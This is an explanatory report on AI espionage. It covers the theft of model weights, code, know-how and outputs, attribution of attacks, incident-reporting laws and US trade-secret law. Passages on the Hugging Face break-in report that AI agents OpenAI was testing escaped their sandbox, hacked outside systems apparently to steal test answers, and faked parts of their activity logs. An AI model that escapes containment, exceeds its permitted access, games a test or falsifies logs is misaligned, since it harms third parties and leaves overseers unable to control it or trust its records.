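# Espionage and theft of AI research and model weights: documented cases and their effects

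## What can be taken from an AI developer, and how

Espionage against AI developers means taking their trained models, software, research methods or hardware designs without permission. Courts have convicted engineers of it, and companies have sued one another over it. The US and British governments have accused Chinese organisations of it, and Beijing has denied spying. People use the word "theft" for different acts, such as copying a file from a server, remembering at a new job what worked at the old one, or asking a rival's chatbot several million questions. Telling these acts apart requires some knowledge of how developers make AI models.

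### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Its developer starts with an architecture, the plan of the calculations the model will perform, and a vast collection of text, code and images. During training, thousands of specialised chips run this material through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training on worked examples and graded attempts teaches the model to answer questions, write programs and decline certain requests. The developer then usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so customers receive answers but not the model itself.

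Making a model costs far more than using one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are now old, but this cost gap still makes a finished model worth stealing.

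### Five things to take

The weights are the closest thing to the product itself. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. RAND reckons the only other requirement is the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model unmonitored, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or, if the developer has not yet released it, use it for AI research. Selling access to the public looks like a poor plan, because the developer has more chips and lower costs and could probably recognise its own model. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model, so the thief still lacks the means to make the next one. The stolen model starts losing value at once, because each better release or comparable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) reduces the reason to steal it. At the pace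 of 2026, this decline takes only months.

Developers use their source code to prepare data, spread training over thousands of chips and serve the finished model. A rival that obtains the code saves engineering time, and an intruder can search it for weaknesses to exploit later. The code is hard to reuse elsewhere because engineers write it around particular chips and internal tools, and anyone without these has to rewrite much of it. It probably stays valuable for a year or two, until the developer has replaced most of it.

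Research know-how includes the training recipe (which data, in what proportions, with what settings and in what order) and the record of failed experiments. Suppose a developer tests ten changes to its method at $2 million each and one of them works. A rival that learns which one can spend $2 million and save the other $18 million. The rival still needs chips, data and people skilled enough to apply the lesson, but unlike a stolen weights file, the lesson carries over to later models. Know-how keeps its value until somebody publishes the same finding or reaches it independently, which may take weeks or years. Records of failed experiments may keep their value longest, since researchers seldom publish them. Know-how is also hard to guard. RAND points out that the architecture alone is so little information that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know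 it than need to copy the weights.

Designs for hardware and data centres describe the chips, the networks that connect them and the systems that divide work among them. They are the hardest material to use, because whoever takes them needs factories or suppliers able to build what they describe. For the same reason they age slowly, over a chip generation or longer. Critics accused Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of illicitly shipping Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed answered that there was "no evidence" of such exports (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Even if the accusation were true, Megaspeed would have broken export rules by shipping chips, which is different from stealing their designs.

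Outputs, the answers a model gives, are the only one of the five assets that a developer routinely provides to outsiders. A taker can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies lawfully distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but disputes arise when a firm distills a rival's model against the rival's terms. The taker needs a reasonably capable model to start from, chips to train it, and a great many answers, and the result is a different model with some of the original's skills. The most prized output is the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, because it shows the model being trained how to reach the solution as well as the solution itself. Developers often hide it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers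 move such reasoning between models, which could have lowered the cost of distilling a competitor. Outputs become outdated as quickly as the model that produced them, but the taker can collect more when the next model goes on sale, unless the developer has closed the taker's accounts.

### Four routes

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who takes or leaks material. Insiders can reach every kind of asset without breaking in, but they still need to exfiltrate the data, which means moving it out of the organisation's systems without permission. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a few hundred pages of notes. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and officials from national security agencies. Although they disagreed about a good deal, they broadly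 agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Intrusion means entering computer systems without permission, whether through a software flaw, a stolen password or a careless supplier. Intruders can reach anything stored on a connected machine. A supplier may be easier to break into than the developer itself. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, told customers that intruders had reached its datasets and other AI-related data in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Some intruders want only the use of a model, so they hijack a company's paid access and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. In those cases the customer pays the bill, and the developer's secrets are not stolen.

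Hiring a rival's staff is lawful, and it transfers know-how better than any document because the new employee can also apply it. Legal trouble starts when the new employee brings files or the new employer asks for them. Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said that fierce competition for engineers and thin intellectual-property protection for AI had led companies to sue competitors and former staff. One such suit failed in June 2026, when a judge found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that the judge also refused to let xAI amend its complaint again.

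Mass querying of a public service yields little beyond the model's outputs. The taker opens many accounts, often through intermediaries who hide where the queries come from, and collects millions of answers. This requires no break-in, and the developer may be paid for each query. In 2024, RAND's experts were unsure how feasible distillation and other AI-specific attacks were. Two years later, this method accounts for the broadest accusations on record. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted over 16 million queries from three Chinese AI companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model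 families.

### Who has a motive

Intelligence services want models and methods that might help their armed forces or national industry, and early knowledge of what an opponent can do. Rival firms want to spend less to develop the same capabilities. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Start-up founders may want to build on their last employer's work, and a few leakers seem to want only to make a model available to everyone.

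One person can belong to several of these groups. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US authorities arrested in 2024, was an insider with his own business interests in China, and prosecutors also alleged that he intended to benefit the Chinese government. In August 2026, a judge upheld the trade-secret theft verdict but overturned the economic-espionage counts for lack of evidence about that government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Criminals can also overlap with other groups, since a gang that resells access to a model need not know whether the buyer is a teenager or a competitor's laboratory.

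A state may also obtain AI research by funding academics. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that a Chinese institute was funding research in AI and other fields on behalf of China's state security service. *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to the institute's projects. China called the allegation "imaginary and purely fabricated" (quoted in Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). If MI5 is right, the academics may not have known whom they were working for, and it is not obvious that anyone stole anything, because the institute paid for the research.

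In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing calls the spying allegations "unsubstantiated". *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) cites a report that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, but adds that it is unclear whether she obtained any information from Huang. According to The Korea Daily, US agencies disagree over whether she was a formal operative or a private citizen whom the state had co-opted.

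### The main cases, 2017 to December 2026

In the table, "proved" means that a court verdict or a guilty plea supports the charge. "Admitted" means that whoever took the material, or the organisation that lost it, acknowledges the event. An admission by the organisation that lost the material does not establish who was responsible. "Alleged" means that only the accuser's word supports the charge so far.

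| Date | What, and from whom | Taker or accused | How the matter stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Self-driving car files, from Google's sister company Waymo | An engineer whose start-up Uber had bought | Proved in part: Uber settled in 2018; the engineer pleaded guilty to one count in 2020 and later received a pardon |
| Early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs, from an OpenAI internal forum | An unidentified hacker | Admitted: OpenAI told its staff that year |
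| March 2023 | Weights of LLaMA, from Meta | An unidentified leaker | Leak undisputed; RAND treats it as irreversible |
| January 2024 | Weights of a new model, from the French developer Mistral | Someone at a customer with early access | Admitted: Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak |
| March 2024 (arrest) | Some 2,000 pages on AI and supercomputing infrastructure, from Google | Linwei Ding, an employee | Theft proved, under appeal; a judge overturned the espionage counts |
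| January 2025 | Model outputs, from OpenAI | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Alleged; DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning |
| 2025–26 | Trade secrets, from xAI | OpenAI, through former xAI staff | Alleged; a judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 |
| 2026 | Over 16 million queries to Claude, from Anthropic | Three Chinese AI companies | Alleged by Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Data drawn from US AI systems through tens of thousands of proxy accounts | China | Alleged by the White House, as The Korea Daily reported |
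| September 2026 | Outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Six China-based firms | Alleged by the NSA, FBI and CISA |
| September 2026 | Academic research in AI and other fields, from UK-based researchers | A Chinese research institute | Alleged by MI5; China denies it |
| October 2026 | Datasets, billing records and access credentials, from Fireworks | Criminal hackers | Admitted by Fireworks |
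| November 2026 | Nothing identified so far, from Nvidia | A businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying | Alleged; China denies it, and Nvidia has "no reason to believe" it lost secrets |

A list like this over-represents cases in which the taker was clumsy or someone chose to sue. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The table contains no proven state theft of frontier weights, but this is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

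### What to ask about a new allegation

The order of the questions matters, because each answer narrows the next.

1. What exactly did the taker obtain, and by which route? If the accuser can name no asset, as in the Nvidia affair so far, there may be a security scandal but there is not yet a theft to assess.
2. How good is the evidence, and who produced it? A trial record deserves more trust than a company's summary of its own logs, and both deserve more than an unnamed official.
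3. Which law, if any, covers the act? Copying files and breaking a chatbot's terms of service may fall under quite different rules.
4. Did a government direct the taking, or stand to benefit from it? This needs its own proof, since in Ding's case the theft verdict survived and the link to a government did not.
5. What did the taker gain? Someone without the chips or the staff to use an asset may hold it until it is worthless.
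6. Was it wrong? The law does not settle this, and developers who complain of copying have themselves trained models on other people's writing.
7. What followed? Consequences often arrive before the proof does. On the day of MI5's alert the British government told universities to stop working with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026).

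## How to weigh an allegation of theft

Seven of the thirteen cases in the table above rest on the accuser's word alone, and the accusers range from a company's lawyers to three US security agencies. Readers can rarely inspect the evidence themselves, but they can ask who else has, what the accuser gains from being believed, and which mistakes that kind of accuser usually makes.

### A scale of evidence

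The scale below starts with the evidence that opponents have had the best chance to attack.

| Evidence | Who has tested it | Interest of the source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment after trial | Defence lawyers, a judge and usually a jury; sometimes an appeal court | Prosecutors want a conviction, but they do not decide the case | People read it as covering more than the charges |
| Guilty plea | A judge, who checks that the admitted facts amount to the crime | The defendant wants a lighter sentence | It covers only what the two sides agreed, and innocent people sometimes plead |
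| Indictment | A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution | Prosecutors want to win, and perhaps to deter others | It overstates motive and foreign links |
| Civil complaint | Nobody, until the other side answers | The plaintiff wants money, or an order that slows a rival | It states suspicions as facts and omits innocent explanations |
| A company's account of its own logs | The company's own staff | The company wants sympathy, or rules that hamper a rival; after a break-in it wants to look secure | It overstates a rival's misconduct or understates the company's losses |
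| Government advisory that withholds its evidence | Analysts inside the agencies | Officials protect their sources and may be serving trade or foreign policy | Readers cannot tell strong evidence from weak, and dissent inside the agencies disappears |
| Anonymous sources in the press | Reporters and editors who know the names | Readers cannot know it | The source saw only part of the events, or has a grievance |

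The order is a starting point, and a complaint with forensic exhibits attached can be stronger evidence than an indictment with few details. Even a court, at the top of the order, decides only the charges before it. Linwei Ding's theft verdict stands but the espionage counts do not, so it is wrong to still call him a convicted spy. The engineer in the Waymo case pleaded guilty to a single count, which does not establish whether he stole the other files that prosecutors accused him of taking.

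Dismissals are also easy to misread. When a defendant asks a US judge to dismiss a civil complaint at the start of a case, the judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The dismissal OpenAI won against xAI in June 2026 therefore leaves open whether xAI's former engineer took anything.

Company logs may be the best evidence, but the company decides who sees them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's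 safeguards had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days, but it contains almost no evidence of what OpenAI knew in May.

An admission that hurts whoever makes it deserves extra weight. Fireworks could expect only trouble from telling customers about the intrusion, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. An assurance from the same company that the intruders took nothing important would deserve less trust.

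Press reports also become less accurate as others retell them. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that China's hackers outnumbered the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to one. In November 2026 the Korea Daily wrote that, by an FBI estimate, China's government-backed hackers outnumber the entire US cybersecurity workforce, a far larger group, by the same ratio. That workforce exceeds a million people, so China would need more than 50 million hackers.

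### From traces to a culprit

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and on whose behalf. Investigators rarely have a witness, so they work from the evidence the perpetrator left behind.

Allegations of theft usually begin with account records, which list names, email addresses, phone numbers and what each account asked for. A phone number that recurs across 500 accounts suggests that one organisation runs them all. But that organisation may be a reseller with dozens of unrelated clients, and if someone has stolen an account's password, the records identify the victim.

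Network data show which machine connected, when, and roughly from where, but they reliably identify only the last machine in the chain of connections. A thief can route traffic through rented servers or other people's hijacked computers, so an address in Shanghai or Ohio does not establish whether the thief is Chinese.

Payment trails are harder to fake, because banks usually verify their customers' identities. But the trail may stop at a reseller or a stolen card. If it leads to an engineer at a rival firm, investigators still have to find out whether the firm asked for the queries or the engineer sent them out of curiosity.

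Timing is the weakest of these traces, and people find it more persuasive than they should. Activity that matches working hours in China also matches working hours in Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia, and automated agents can run at any hour. A burst of queries just after a new model comes out may come from a competitor copying it, or from the many companies that try a new model in its first week.

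Several traces that agree are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If the account, the address and the payment all came through the same reseller, they count as a single piece of evidence about the reseller.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a victim can detect and stop an attack without learning who was behind it. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face had found more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours and had shut the attack down by itself. It still did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, apparently to steal the test's answers. OpenAI held the decisive records, and even those had to be read carefully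 because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, how people would have described the same acts if a foreign state had committed them. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he answered. If OpenAI had said nothing, outsiders might well have concluded that it was espionage.

### Taken, by whom, and on whose orders

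A headline such as "China stole a US company's AI" combines three claims that each need their own evidence: somebody took the material, a particular organisation did the taking, and a government directed it.

To show that somebody took the material, the owner needs a record of data leaving its systems or a copy held by someone who should not have it, because a break-in alone does not prove theft. When OpenAI came forward about the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, it was still unclear whether any customer data had been taken.

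Identifying who took the material does not show which organisation, if any, was behind it. An employee may copy files for a new employer, for a company they hope to found, or out of habit. Useful evidence of government direction would be an order or payment from officials, or a report back to them. The taker's nationality, a state subsidy to the firm, or a benefit to national industry is as consistent with ordinary commercial motives as with government direction.

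Doubts about the separate claims in an allegation compound. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that somebody took the material, 80% sure that the named firm did it if anybody did, and 50% sure that a government gave the order if the firm did it. The chance that all three claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%, even though the reader considered each step at least 50% likely.

The Korea Daily's article shows how separate claims get combined. It presented Ding's documents, the queries to Anthropic's Claude and the academic funding that MI5 described as parts of a "total mobilization" by Beijing. It did not mention that three months earlier a judge had overturned the counts tying Ding to the Chinese government. No court has found that the Chinese government directed any of the three cases.

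### The break-in at OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Outsiders learned of this in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The reporter relied on two people who knew about the incident and declined to be named because the information was sensitive.

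According to these two people, OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state. The company did not report the break-in to the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

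The story relies on anonymous sources, which rank at the bottom of the scale, and the newspaper disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. But the core of the story is fairly reliable, because two people gave the account, a former employee had alluded to the breach on a podcast under his own name, and OpenAI did not deny it in the replies the newspaper printed.

The hacker's identity is the weakest part of the account. "No known ties" to a foreign government means only that OpenAI had found none, and because the police did not investigate, nobody outside the company tested that conclusion. Ruling out a foreign state is also an attribution, and the executives who made it had a reason to prefer it, since it let them avoid reporting the breach to the FBI. The loss is just as hard to measure, because staff discussions can contain valuable know-how but nobody has published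 a list of what the hacker read.

The former employee was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. After the breach, he sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

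Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and the newspaper quoted no document that would settle it. The dismissal came after the memo, but that fits either account. The breach supports Aschenbrenner's general point that outsiders could get at research secrets, but it is not evidence that China had tried.

### Why so much stays hidden

The public learned of the theft from the forum more than a year later, and only because insiders talked. Other thefts may never become public. A developer may not notice that a departing engineer kept some notes, or may mistake a rival's queries for ordinary use. If it does notice, disclosing the theft can alarm customers and investors and show other intruders where to attack. Settlements keep evidence out of open court, and intelligence agencies stay silent to protect their sources.

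A company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no security incident. In July 2026, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models escaping their test environments, and warned that other developers might have had them too. By September, Meta had disclosed unauthorised access by its own systems, according to Mission Local. Mission Local also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed.

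### Which thefts a developer must report

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required some reports since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has much the same wording but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's reporting rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

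| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| Must a developer report stolen weights? | Only if the theft causes death or bodily injury | Only if the theft causes death or bodily injury | Yes, with or without injury |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 5 days after becoming aware |
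| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | Reports are confidential |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours and require the report to go to the police or another suitable authority. California's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also accepts confidential reports from the public.

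The injury condition excludes nearly every theft developers would worry about. A developer has no duty to report a theft if the thief copies the weights and quietly runs the model on other computers. If the stolen model later contributes to an injury, that injury may occur months after the theft and in another country, and the developer may never learn of the connection.

Legislators in California and New York had considered wider wording. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* (2025) notes that late amendments added the injury condition to the California bill. An earlier New York State Senate bill counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even without injury. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency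 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature then aligned it with California's law.

Both state laws also require developers to report catastrophic harm, which includes more than $1 billion of damage to property, whether tangible or intangible. The damage must come from something a frontier model does, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. A person copying a model's weights does not meet that test, however valuable the weights are, though a model stealing another company's weights unsupervised might. New York's law adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

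The EU code is broader. It lists the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, and its glossary covers access to "weights or associated assets" by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. After the first report, the developer must provide an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

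Only signatories have accepted these terms, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and as adopted it allowed the Commission to fine them from August 2026. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and secretly copying a file may cause no such harm. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

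In December 2026, a developer in California does not have to tell the state that its best model's weights were stolen, as long as nobody gets hurt. Neither state law treats the theft of source code, training recipes, research discussions or chip designs as an incident in itself, and neither covers the mass collection of a model's answers. The EU code does not name these either, although "associated assets" could be read to include some of them. If a hacker copied OpenAI's staff forum again, the company could keep the breach from California's authorities, as it did in 2023. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but that duty applies only to personal information, so it does not cover research secrets.

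Employees are another possible source of information, but their protection is narrow. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. A company does not violate the law by staying silent about a theft it need not report. An employee would have a stronger claim to protection by showing that the company had ignored its own published plan for securing unreleased weights, because large developers must follow those plans. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify.

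The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of SB 53. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because an agency that receives a report of every stolen password will miss the serious incidents. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

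*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that a government hardly needs a special report to learn of mass injury, and that developers should report model theft even when it has harmed nobody. The paper accepts that urgent paperwork can distract a company from stopping an attack, so it suggests a brief notice first and the details later. The proposal would cover stolen weights but might not have covered the forum.

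OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are still proposals, and the injury condition remains in the law.

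## What the law counts as theft

A developer can sue over a theft even if it has no duty to report it, and prosecutors can charge the thief. Ordinary theft law fits these cases poorly because someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. American lawyers therefore rely on trade-secret law, computer-misuse law and contract law, and a single act can violate all three or none of them.

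### Two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832). Both cover stealing a trade secret, obtaining it by deception, copying or sending it without authorisation, and receiving it while knowing it was stolen, as well as attempting or conspiring to do any of these. The crimes differ mainly in what the taker must have intended or known.

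| Element | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets | Section 1831: economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it controls |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind about the benefit | The taker intends it | The taker intends it or knows it will follow |
| Harm to the owner | The taker intends it or knows it will follow | Not required |
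| Link to trade | The secret relates to a product or service used in, or meant for, interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Maximum for an organisation, per count | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

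The maximum penalties for individuals are those reported for Linwei Ding's charges in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They are a poor guide to actual sentences because judges also weigh the federal sentencing guidelines (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). For an organisation, the value of the secret includes the research costs it avoided, which could raise the fine for stealing a frontier model far above the fixed sums.

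If an engineer emails a training recipe to a friend who runs a private start-up in Shenzhen, prosecutors have a good case under section 1832, because the friend gains, the employer loses, and the engineer knew both would happen. For section 1831, they must also show that the engineer intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, directly or through an agent or an organisation it substantially controls or sponsors. The start-up's location in China does not prove this. The espionage counts against Ding failed on this element.

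Section 1831 can also be the easier charge when a spy gives model weights to a foreign army, because the theft may bring nobody an economic benefit, which matters only under section 1832. Someone who posts the weights online for anyone to use, without intending to help a government, might escape both charges, although prosecutors could argue that the leaker meant other companies to profit.

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied source code from the bank's high-speed trading system before leaving for a new job. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the bank used the system itself and never meant to sell it. That December, Congress broadened the commerce element of section 1832 to cover secrets related to services as well as products. Without that change, the law might not have covered an AI developer's private training software.

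In 1998, in a case about the manufacture of a cancer drug, an appeals court held that prosecutors who charge attempted theft do not have to prove that the information was a real trade secret. The FBI can therefore run a sting with worthless documents, and a conviction for attempted theft does not prove that anyone obtained a secret.

### The civil test

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. It comes down to four questions.

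1. Does the information have value because others do not know it? Unreleased weights and records of failed experiments easily qualify. A method that somebody has published does not, even if the developer still stamps it confidential.
2. Did the owner take reasonable measures to keep it secret? Courts look for confidentiality agreements, limits on who can open a file and logs of who did. The measures need not be perfect, so a successful theft does not defeat the claim. But a developer that lets every employee download its weights would struggle here.
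3. Did the defendant acquire, disclose or use the secret? Acquiring it is enough, so a person who takes a file and never opens it can still be liable. A company that only received the secret is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly.
4. Were the means improper? The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying by electronic or other means, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break it. It excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how its maker built it.

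The exclusions in the fourth question protect much ordinary competition. Two laboratories that read the same papers often develop the same technique independently within months of each other, and the second is not liable to the first.

An owner who wins a lawsuit can get a court order against further use, plus damages for its own loss or the taker's gain. If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* notes that victims may also recover their lawyers' fees.

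The third question is hardest to settle when the defendant is a rival company rather than the person who took the files. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Even if a stolen file reaches the rival, its effect may be impossible to trace. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles trade-secret cases, points out that developers cannot fully explain how particular inputs shape their own models. An outsider has even less chance of linking one stolen document to one ability of a finished model. The owner can avoid part of this difficulty by suing over the acquisition alone, but large damages usually depend on showing what the taker gained.

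### Break-ins and broken promises

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. It applies to intruders whatever the files contain, so prosecutors do not need to prove that the information was a trade secret.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seldom applies to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper reason for the search did not make it computer fraud. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has permission to open a file does not commit computer fraud by copying it for a competitor, but may still be guilty of stealing a trade secret.

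Breach of contract is the broadest of these claims and carries the least stigma. Employees promise confidentiality, and customers accept terms of service when they open an account. A company suing for breach does not have to show that anything was secret. But it can sue only whoever made the promise, it usually recovers only its own loss, and a breach of contract alone does not carry a prison sentence.

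AI developers both make and face such claims. *Defending the Algorithm* (2026), published by DRI, an association of defence lawyers, counts Reddit's suit against Anthropic among the first cases to test terms of service in this field. Reddit accuses Anthropic of violating its terms by collecting users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic disputes the claims.

| | Weights copied from a server | Documents taken by an employee | Answers collected from a public service |
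|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret? | Yes, unless the developer has released them | Usually, if nobody has published the contents | Doubtful; arguable for hidden reasoning |
| Improper means? | Yes | Yes, if the employee owed a duty of secrecy | Unsettled |
| Computer misuse? | Yes for an outsider; usually not for staff with access | Usually not | Unsettled; likelier with false accounts |
| Breach of contract? | Only if the taker had promised something | Almost always | Yes, if the taker accepted terms that forbid it |
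| Copyright? | Unsettled | Usually, for text and code that people wrote | Doubtful |

### Distillation

The law is mostly unsettled for the conduct in the table's right-hand column, which includes the largest accusations on record. Beck Reed Riden found no published decision on whether distilling a rival's model is trade-secret theft, so lawyers argue from related cases.

Breach of contract looks like the simplest claim. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of violating its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). But if the copier paid for its queries, the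 developer has to show some other loss, such as customers who left for the cheaper copy.

Copyright law may also be an obstacle. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had copied public posts in bulk. The judge reasoned that X was using its terms to build a private copyright system over material that its users owned. An AI developer's position may be no stronger, because American copyright protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in 2025, and a model's answers often have no human author. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive.

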